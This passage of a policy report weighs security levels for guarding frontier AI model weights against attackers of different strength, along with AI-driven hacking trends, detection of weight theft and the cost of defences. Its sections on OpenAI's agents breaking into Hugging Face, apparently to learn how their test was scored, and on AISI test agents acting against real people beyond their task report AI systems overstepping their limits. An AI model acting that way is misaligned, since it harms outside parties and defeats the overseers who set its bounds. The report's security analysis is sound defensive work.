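Some parts of the argument can rest on measurements, such as the time a thief would need to copy the weights out without anyone noticing. An intruder who controlled a server running the model might try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking whether the replies are ones the model should have produced, which limits how much an intruder can hide in them. The paper estimates that this check would lengthen the covert theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200.

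A regulator can compare that number with what her rule assumes about the attacker. RAND allots a year to an OC4 operation, so an attacker at that level would still have time for a theft that takes 200 days. The delay helps only if the company catches the intruder or the weights lose most of their value before the theft is complete.

Suppose the security team has a 20 percent chance each month of noticing the intruder. A thief who needs one day to finish copying will almost certainly get away, while one who needs 200 days has about a 23 percent chance. To bring that down to 5 percent, the company would have to stretch the copying to more than 13 months. But 20 percent a month may be very optimistic, because RAND says most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. If the monthly chance of detection is 3 percent, the thief who needs 200 days gets away about 82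 percent of the time.

The company therefore needs to measure its detection rate as well as the copying time. It can estimate the detection rate by seeing how long test intruders stay hidden, though a state's intruders would probably stay hidden for longer. The SAFE-AI plan would already have developers report how quickly they detect and respond to incidents. But that figure leaves out intruders nobody has found, so it would make a company with poor monitoring look better than it is.

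The copying time also covers only one kind of theft, and not an employee who walks out with a drive or a spy who finds an old backup. The estimate holds only if the intruder can't also control the machines that do the checking. The researchers tested their method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. They say it can help companies move from SL3 to SL4, which is a weaker claim than saying it would stop an OC4 operation.

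### Trials that could change people's minds

Supporters of a named attacker can accept that nobody will ever prove an OC4 operation would fail, but argue that engineers approve bridges without waiting for the worst storm and that a company has to make some prediction about attackers before it can plan its defences. Supporters of attacker-agnostic baselines can reply that engineers have measured many storms, while most of the best state operations never become public. A certificate for stopping OC4 might therefore be worse than having no certificate if customers and officials took it literally.

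The critics are right about the certificate, at least for now. A regulator who names OC4 could instead certify what she knows, for instance that a specified team failed to steal the weights in eight months, that a panel found no open route, and that covert copying through the customer interface would take at least a year. The law would still name the attacker, which would determine the team's resources and the routes the panel had to consider. She could certify much less for OC5, because no commercial team can fully imitate that attacker and the experts disagree most about it. Thiergart and colleagues will need some other way to tell whether a site built to their SL5 draft works.

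A trial could test the disagreement between RAND's experts. The government could set up two sites, one built to SL3 and the other to SL4, each guarding a worthless file the size of a real model. The experts would write down their predictions, and then teams with the staff, money and time of an OC4 operation would attack both sites. If SL3 held repeatedly, the experts who think it is enough would have a much better case, and a cheap list of controls might be enough. If the attackers beat SL3 but not SL4, that would be evidence that the levels help predict whether a site can withstand such an attack, and a rule naming OC4 would look far more workable. If both sites fell quickly, nobody should certify either as protection against a state.

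Attacking each site four times at OC4's upper budget would cost about $80 million, not counting the buildings. That is a lot for an experiment but less than the reported cost of training some individual models. Attacking each site once would be cheaper and would still be informative if the attack succeeded.

A much cheaper trial would test the inspectors. The government could give five audit teams, working separately, the same security plan and test network with a dozen deliberate flaws. If most of the teams found most of the flaws and reached the same verdict, it would be harder to argue that outcome-based rules depend on the auditor's personal judgment. If one team approved a network that another failed, a regulator would have good reason to keep using a list of controls until the inspectors improved.

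## Whether attacker categories stay valid as AI joins the attack

Before the government staged such attacks, it would have to decide how much AI to let the attackers use. RAND ranks attackers by people, money and time, and its experts estimated in 2024 what each category could do. AI models can now do much of the work of breaking into a network. If ten people can hand most of their work to AI agents, a company that prepared for a ten-person team in 2024 may no longer be able to stop one.

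RAND's description of OC3 refers to ten experienced professionals but doesn't specify their tools. If it means professionals with the tools of 2024, an amateur whose AI agents do equally well is mounting an OC3 operation. The category still describes the same level of capability, but far more people belong in it. If it means professionals with today's tools, the same ten people are still OC3, but they can do more than RAND's scores assume, and SL3 may no longer stop them. A company would prefer the 2024 reading because it requires less security, so a law that copied the definition should state which year's tools it means.

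RAND reprinted all five definitions unchanged in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights. The report warns that rapid progress in AI creates new weaknesses, but its expert workshop took place in May 2025, before most of the evidence below.

### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

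The group relied mostly on publicly available tools, and Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially run similar attacks. But this group was well resourced and had a state behind it, so the case is good evidence that a state can use fewer people and much weaker evidence that a gang can carry out the attacks a state can. Claude's results also included logins that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check them. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and the percentages are Anthropic's own estimates.

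It isn't clear that AI helps weak attackers most, either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including ransomware by OC3 groups and the disruption of infrastructure by OC4 groups, by estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. In these models, the AI of the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine, but it didn't consistently favour weak or strong attackers. If that is right, RAND's ranking might stay valid even as its scores go out of date. However, human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, and language models simulating experts produced the other estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

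### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has firmer numbers from simulated networks (cyber ranges). One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so testers can measure how far an unsuccessful run got.

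In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also solved a second range that the earlier version had failed.

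AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, a rate that would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI can't yet tell whether they mark a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and these two models solved nearly all of them, so the tasks are now too short to measure the best models properly.

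AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the network in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

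These networks differ from a frontier developer's in important ways. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. AISI had switched off one of the Windows protections, and a misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

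In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AISI's results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He said they also aren't evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a bigger budget or a human guide might improve them. The tests are also more relevant to RAND's scores than to its higher security levels, because RAND assumed an average technology company with only basic protection when it set the scores.

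The price is perhaps the hardest result to reconcile with RAND's categories. At $168 a run, an OC1 amateur's $1,000 would pay for five runs and an OC2 professional's $10,000 for 59. Neither could simply buy these runs, though, because AISI tested the models without the safeguards that public versions have. They would have to get around those safeguards, steal a model, or use one whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 such open models were six to ten months behind the leading models in hacking ability. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though it warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability. Access to a capable model without safeguards is therefore a separate resource, which RAND's definitions don't mention.

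### What $1 million of AI labour would have to do

Suppose a crime syndicate at the top of OC3 has ten people, six months and $1 million. Its members can do five person-years of work. An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, so AI agents would have to do the other 95 person-years, or about 190,000 hours. If the syndicate spends half its budget on AI, it can pay about $2.60 for the equivalent of one skilled hour. It would match OC4's labour only if three things were true:

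- **The AI is cheap enough.** A $168 run would have to replace about 64 hours of skilled work. The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours, and Zero Energy is harder, but AISI doesn't seem to have published a human time for it.
- **The AI needs little supervision.** Agents would have to do 95 percent of the work. If they did 90 percent, the most that Anthropic reported, people would have to do ten person-years, twice what the syndicate has.
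- **The AI's skills are broad enough.** The $500,000 would pay for almost 3,000 runs, but copies of one model may all miss the same flaw, while 100 specialists would bring different knowledge.

Speed would not be an obstacle, since the syndicate could finish all the runs in six months with about 11 going at once.

Even then, the syndicate would lack a state's legal cover, trained agents and break-in teams. RAND considers eight methods feasible only for states, and probably only one of them, reconstructing a model through its public interface, can be done without people on the ground, special equipment or influence over a company. The syndicate also couldn't buy in six months the kind of foothold a state has if it recruited someone at a chip supplier five years ago.

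The syndicate could still spend its other $500,000 on bribes, which RAND already thought likely to work for OC3 attackers. The syndicate would then fall between OC3 and OC4. A company worried about such an attacker should add SL4's digital defences before it starts vetting investors.

### An intruder that belonged to a developer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

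The agents don't fit any of RAND's categories, which describe people with a budget. They attacked Hugging Face from outside, with no hostile government or criminal gang behind them. If the same agents had attacked OpenAI's systems, they would have resembled insiders, but the threat of prison would not have deterred them. A rule that named only "nation-state adversaries" would not cover them.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents in one of its cyber tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. The SL5 draft leaves models that act this way to a later version, but a legislator could name the developer's own models as a separate attacker and specify what access to assume they have.

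### Keeping the categories current

Nobody seems to have published a schedule for revising RAND's categories. According to Engadget, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That may be a reason to set a schedule, because RAND's scores predate 2025.

A law could give its attacker categories an expiry date. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold in two years, so a review every two years would probably be too slow. Even a yearly review could come late, as AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy suggests. Rosen and Covino want American intelligence officials to define warning signs that AI is nearing a dangerous threshold, each tied to a response. A legislator could similarly require a review whenever a model defeats a network with active defenders. A company can't rebuild its data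 centre every year, but AI has so far changed hacking much more than physical break-ins, so the frequent reviews could cover only the digital controls.

She could also define the attacker by what it can do. For example, the company might have to stop anyone who can take over a well-defended office network within a week, find new zero-days, and get help from one employee. The requirement would be the same whether the attacker was ten people or ten thousand agents. Zhang found a partial precedent in the AI developer Magic's 2024 policy, which describes a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. The student is misusing Magic's model rather than stealing it, but the description counts computing power among the attacker's resources.

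A definition like this depends on good tests, and Zhang asks how many attempts a test should allow. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of independent runs is almost certain to succeed at least once in 100. At $168 each, those runs would cost $16,800, which a syndicate could easily afford. However, failed attempts might alert the company.

A cruder remedy is to require one level more than currently seems necessary. *Closing the AI Security Gap* did something similar with its OC4 minimum. The extra level would give companies a margin if AI improves faster than expected, but they would have to pay for defences against spies and break-ins, the kinds of attack AI has changed least.

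### Whether defenders gain as much

If AI strengthens defenders as much as attackers, the categories may need less revision. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides the best experimental evidence for this. On simulated networks, AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time without active defenders, but only 0 to 55 percent of the time against AI defenders. In a military scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a business scenario, attackers took three times as long and compromised 45 percent fewer machines. The results depended heavily on how well the defenders could monitor activity on the network.

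AI can also find flaws before an attacker does. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform, and found a previously unknown misconfiguration that let malicious users impersonate others. Meserole calls models used this way "friendly attackers". He also argues that recent gains in hacking ability follow a long-standing trend, so they shouldn't have surprised anyone.

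Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes some sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. That is somewhat reassuring, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that by December separate AI-assisted attacks had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

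Rosen and Covino expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments help them. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to find the flaws, fix them, and make sure the fixes don't break anything. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving trusted defenders, such as the makers of operating systems and security products, fuller access to powerful models than other users. It also proposes continually reassessing who gets what access as AI and the defenders change.

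A frontier developer is unusually well placed to defend itself because it can use its newest model before anyone else and has plenty of computing power to run it. This advantage lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI is seven to eight months behind America's. If a developer takes a year to fix the flaws its model finds, a Chinese intelligence service could have four months or more to find and exploit the same flaws.

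## Whether the protection is worth its cost

Everything on the lists for SL4 and SL5, including finding and fixing flaws, takes money and staff time. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what either level would cost a developer in total. The benefit is also hard to price.

### What the defences cost

The one large figure in circulation is Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale SL5 sites, but it includes chips and power that any big data centre needs. The cost of delay may be a better starting point. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over the site's life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. The estimate covers delays from permits and electricity, but a month spent installing metal shielding would cost the owner just as much as a month spent waiting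 for either.

Suppose SL4 measures delay such a site by three months, at a cost of about $125 million. In the example from the start of this report, a theft cost everyone a combined $2.3 billion, so the measures would pay for themselves if they made that theft about five percentage points less likely. At a site ten times as large, the same delay might cost $1.25 billion, and the measures would have to make the theft 54 percentage points less likely. A larger site may hold a model worth more to a thief, though, which would lower the reduction needed. Planning early also helps because, as IAPS points out, security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset.

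Some costs continue after the site opens. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, warns that monitoring methods that work in an ordinary office may be infeasible at the rate AI data centres move data. It adds that lost computing time complicates any decision to contain an intruder. Most alarms are false, and if a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, stopping them for a day to investigate one alarm costs $4.8 million.

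Almost the only public figure on staffing is Anthropic's old estimate that 5 to 10 percent of its employees would do security or related work, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls vague. At a company with 4,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, that would be $100 million to $200 million a year. The estimate was for ASL-3, which did not cover states that target the company, so stopping OC4 would cost more. But developers have already paid part of that cost. Anthropic controls which software its machines run and limits outgoing data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts the first as an SL4 measure and the second as progress towards one.

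The largest companies can afford this protection. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A smaller developer would find it much harder, because much of the cost doesn't shrink with the company. A security programme that costs $100 million a year takes 0.5 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 percent at one that earns $500 million. Mitch and colleagues warn about this barrier to small firms. A rule could lower it by covering only dangerous models and letting small developers rent space in a site that already meets the standard.

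Developers probably worry most that security will slow their research, and there is no figure for how much it would. RAND says the highly secure data centres it has designed are unsuitable for general use because they have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software might suit a model that answers questions for a ministry, but researchers who rewrite their code several times a day couldn't work with it.

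### What has leaked so far

No confirmed theft of model weights seems to have come to light since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found none as of December 2025, although a company could suffer one and have no legal duty to report it. What the public knows about is a handful of lesser lapses:

| Incident | What got out | What apparently did not |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging system, 2023 | Private information about the company's technology | Model weights |
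| Intruders enter Microsoft's email systems | Access to email | Model weights |
| Anthropic misconfigures its web publishing system, March 2026 | Information about Claude Mythos Preview, earlier than planned | The model |
| Anthropic exposes source code by mistake, March 2026 | Code for its Claude Code application | The weights of the models behind it |
| An unauthorised group reaches Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, April 2026 | Use of a model too dangerous for public release | A copy of the weights |

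Anthropic's two mistakes in March happened without an attacker. These incidents support doing SL2 and SL3 properly, but they do little to justify shielding a building against radio leaks. They also don't rule out more difficult attempts, because clumsy attacks and accidents are the most likely to become public.

State operations often stay hidden for years, and so do the software flaws they use. RAND cites a 2017 study that found an average of 6.9 years between when someone who writes attacks discovers a flaw and when an outsider publicly discloses it. If a state used such a flaw to copy a model in 2024, the public might not learn of the flaw until 2031, and might learn of the theft even later.

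The lack of news about a stolen frontier model is stronger evidence against some kinds of thief than others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen one, and a 20 percent chance that the public would know by now if it had. The lack of news should lower her estimate only to about 26 percent. If an employee posted the weights online, the public would almost certainly find out, so the lack of news is nearly proof that this hasn't happened with a leading closed model. Criminals fall in between, since they might reveal the theft by demanding a ransom or trying to sell their copy.

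Because states hide their operations, a lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence against theft by states, but it isn't evidence for theft either. Someone who put the chance of theft at 30 percent has no reason to raise that estimate to 60 percent because of a lack of reports.

Even a victim that notices a break-in may not know who did it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the whole operation. The German broadcaster DW reported that Hugging Face's co-founder suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated. He was right, but OpenAI had strong reasons to admit responsibility that a foreign intelligence service wouldn't have.

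### Is it enough to guard the weights?

A developer could keep its weights safe and still lose much of its lead. Other companies might publish an equally good model, customers might train a similar model on its answers, or an employee might tell outsiders how it was made.

Epoch AI estimates that open models in 2026 lag about four months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies by task. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot concedes its open model, Kimi K3, trails the top American models, but says the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

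A short lag between closed and open models limits what security can achieve. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an equally good open model appears in August. Someone who steals the weights in January has them seven months before everyone else can download an equivalent. The value of preventing the theft depends on what the world can do in those seven months, such as fixing the software flaws the model can find. Prevention would be worth more for a model that never goes on sale, or for one trained in a dangerous specialty that no open developer has pursued.

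*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which studies whether companies should publish their weights, argues that anyone who says withholding them gains time should name the people it would delay, list the other models those people could use, and say what protection could be ready by when. The same test applies to theft, but hardly anyone arguing for or against SL4 has tried to meet it. The paper lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the expected harm from attackers who could act only if a model were easy to get.

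Customers can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). The copy is usually worse than the original, but it takes far less work than building a model from scratch. RAND credits distillation with part of the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. (Companies also distil their own models, so this isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied a rival.) Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, so a developer has to watch for suspicious customers and limit how much they can ask. Customers can't distil a model that only the company's own staff use, which is a good reason to spend the most on guarding internal models.

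If distillation is part of the reason open models are only four months behind, better protection of closed models' answers might lengthen that lag and make those models' weights more worth guarding.

### Knowledge that can leave in a conversation

RAND's July 2026 report covers algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models by half about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of techniques could do a $300 million training run for a little over $100 million.

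RAND consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, 38 of them carried over from its work on model weights. The six new ones include questioning former employees, coaxing secrets out of current ones and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts ranked human sources as the most serious threat. They noted that some of the most valuable ideas are also the smallest, such as the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which somebody could have given away in a chat at a party.

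The report sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five attackers. A company has to meet a suitable level for its weights first and then add these measures:

- At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it.
- At ISL3, the company divides its secrets into formal compartments, labels its documents and bans personal devices for AI research.
- At ISL4, employees report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved places. The company may plant false information to trace a leak.
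- At ISL5, nobody works remotely on protected insights, nobody belongs to more than one of the most secret compartments, and some staff may live on site.

The ban on belonging to two compartments would especially hinder AI research. An engineer who knows how the company cleans its training data often needs to know how the model will use that data. And at any security level, a researcher who leaves for a competitor takes what she knows with her.

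Weights and insights also appeal to different thieves. A terrorist group can run a stolen model but has no use for a training recipe, because it lacks the chips, data and engineers to follow one. A rival state has all of these and can apply the recipe to every model it trains afterwards. So the attackers SL5 is meant to stop would lose least by stealing only the insights. RAND says a company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. A rule requiring the same combination could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it might do little to preserve a country's lead over a capable rival.

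Guarding the weights still hurts that rival somewhat, particularly if it is short of chips.

### Paying now or waiting

The experts at RAND's workshop generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be very expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost for a particular company. People from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

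People who favor paying for the protection now point to construction times. RAND says that the isolated facilities for ISL5 can take years to build and accredit, and the SL5 draft puts buildings and chips first for the same reason. Suppose shielding adds $1 billion to a new site, while fitting it later would cost $4 billion. Then a company that sees more than a 25 percent chance of needing it would expect to save money by paying now. Nevo points out that having the means of protection ready doesn't in itself slow anyone down. Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware that controls access to model weights could also help countries verify one another's promises about how they use AI.

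Those who favour waiting can reply that a company might spend the $1 billion on the wrong defence. If rivals get the insights anyway, or open models catch up, the shielding protects very little. Security technology also improves, so a later purchase may be better and cheaper. But the evidence they are waiting for could be a theft, and a defence bought after that would be too late to prevent it.

Competitiveness is a stronger argument for waiting. If security slows research by 20 percent, a year's work takes 15 months. By one estimate mentioned earlier, America leads China by seven or eight months, so the country would give up three months of its lead to protect the rest. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worthwhile only if it makes a theft about 40 percentage points less likely. With a 5 percent slowdown, the figure is about eight points. This rough calculation overstates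 the benefit of security in one way, since stolen weights wouldn't teach China how to train the next model. But it also leaves out the harm to anyone a stolen model is used against.

Given these numbers, it seems sensible to pay early for walls, shielding and chip designs, which take years but barely affect a researcher's day. Bans on travel or on typing code next to the weights seriously disrupt work every day, and a company can introduce many of them later, so they are better kept for models that warrant them. Staff vetting fits neither group neatly, because it takes time to set up and bothers people from the start.

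Several facts could move a reasonable person from one side to the other:

| What someone could find out | Result that favours paying now | Result that favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| How much SL4 or SL5 working conditions slow research | A few percent | 20 percent or more |
| Whether a test team can steal weights from an SL3 site | It succeeds quickly | It fails repeatedly |
| Whether a state has stolen frontier weights | A confirmed case, even an old one | Good intelligence that states are after something else |
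| How far open models lag in the most dangerous skills | A year or more | A few weeks |
| How rivals learn a developer's techniques | Mostly from stolen files | Mostly by hiring people or working them out independently |
| What it costs to add protection to a finished data centre | Several times the cost of building it in | About the same |

The first of these may be the easiest to learn. A developer could enroll one of its own research groups for a few months in the kind of productivity trial that the SL5 team has suggested.
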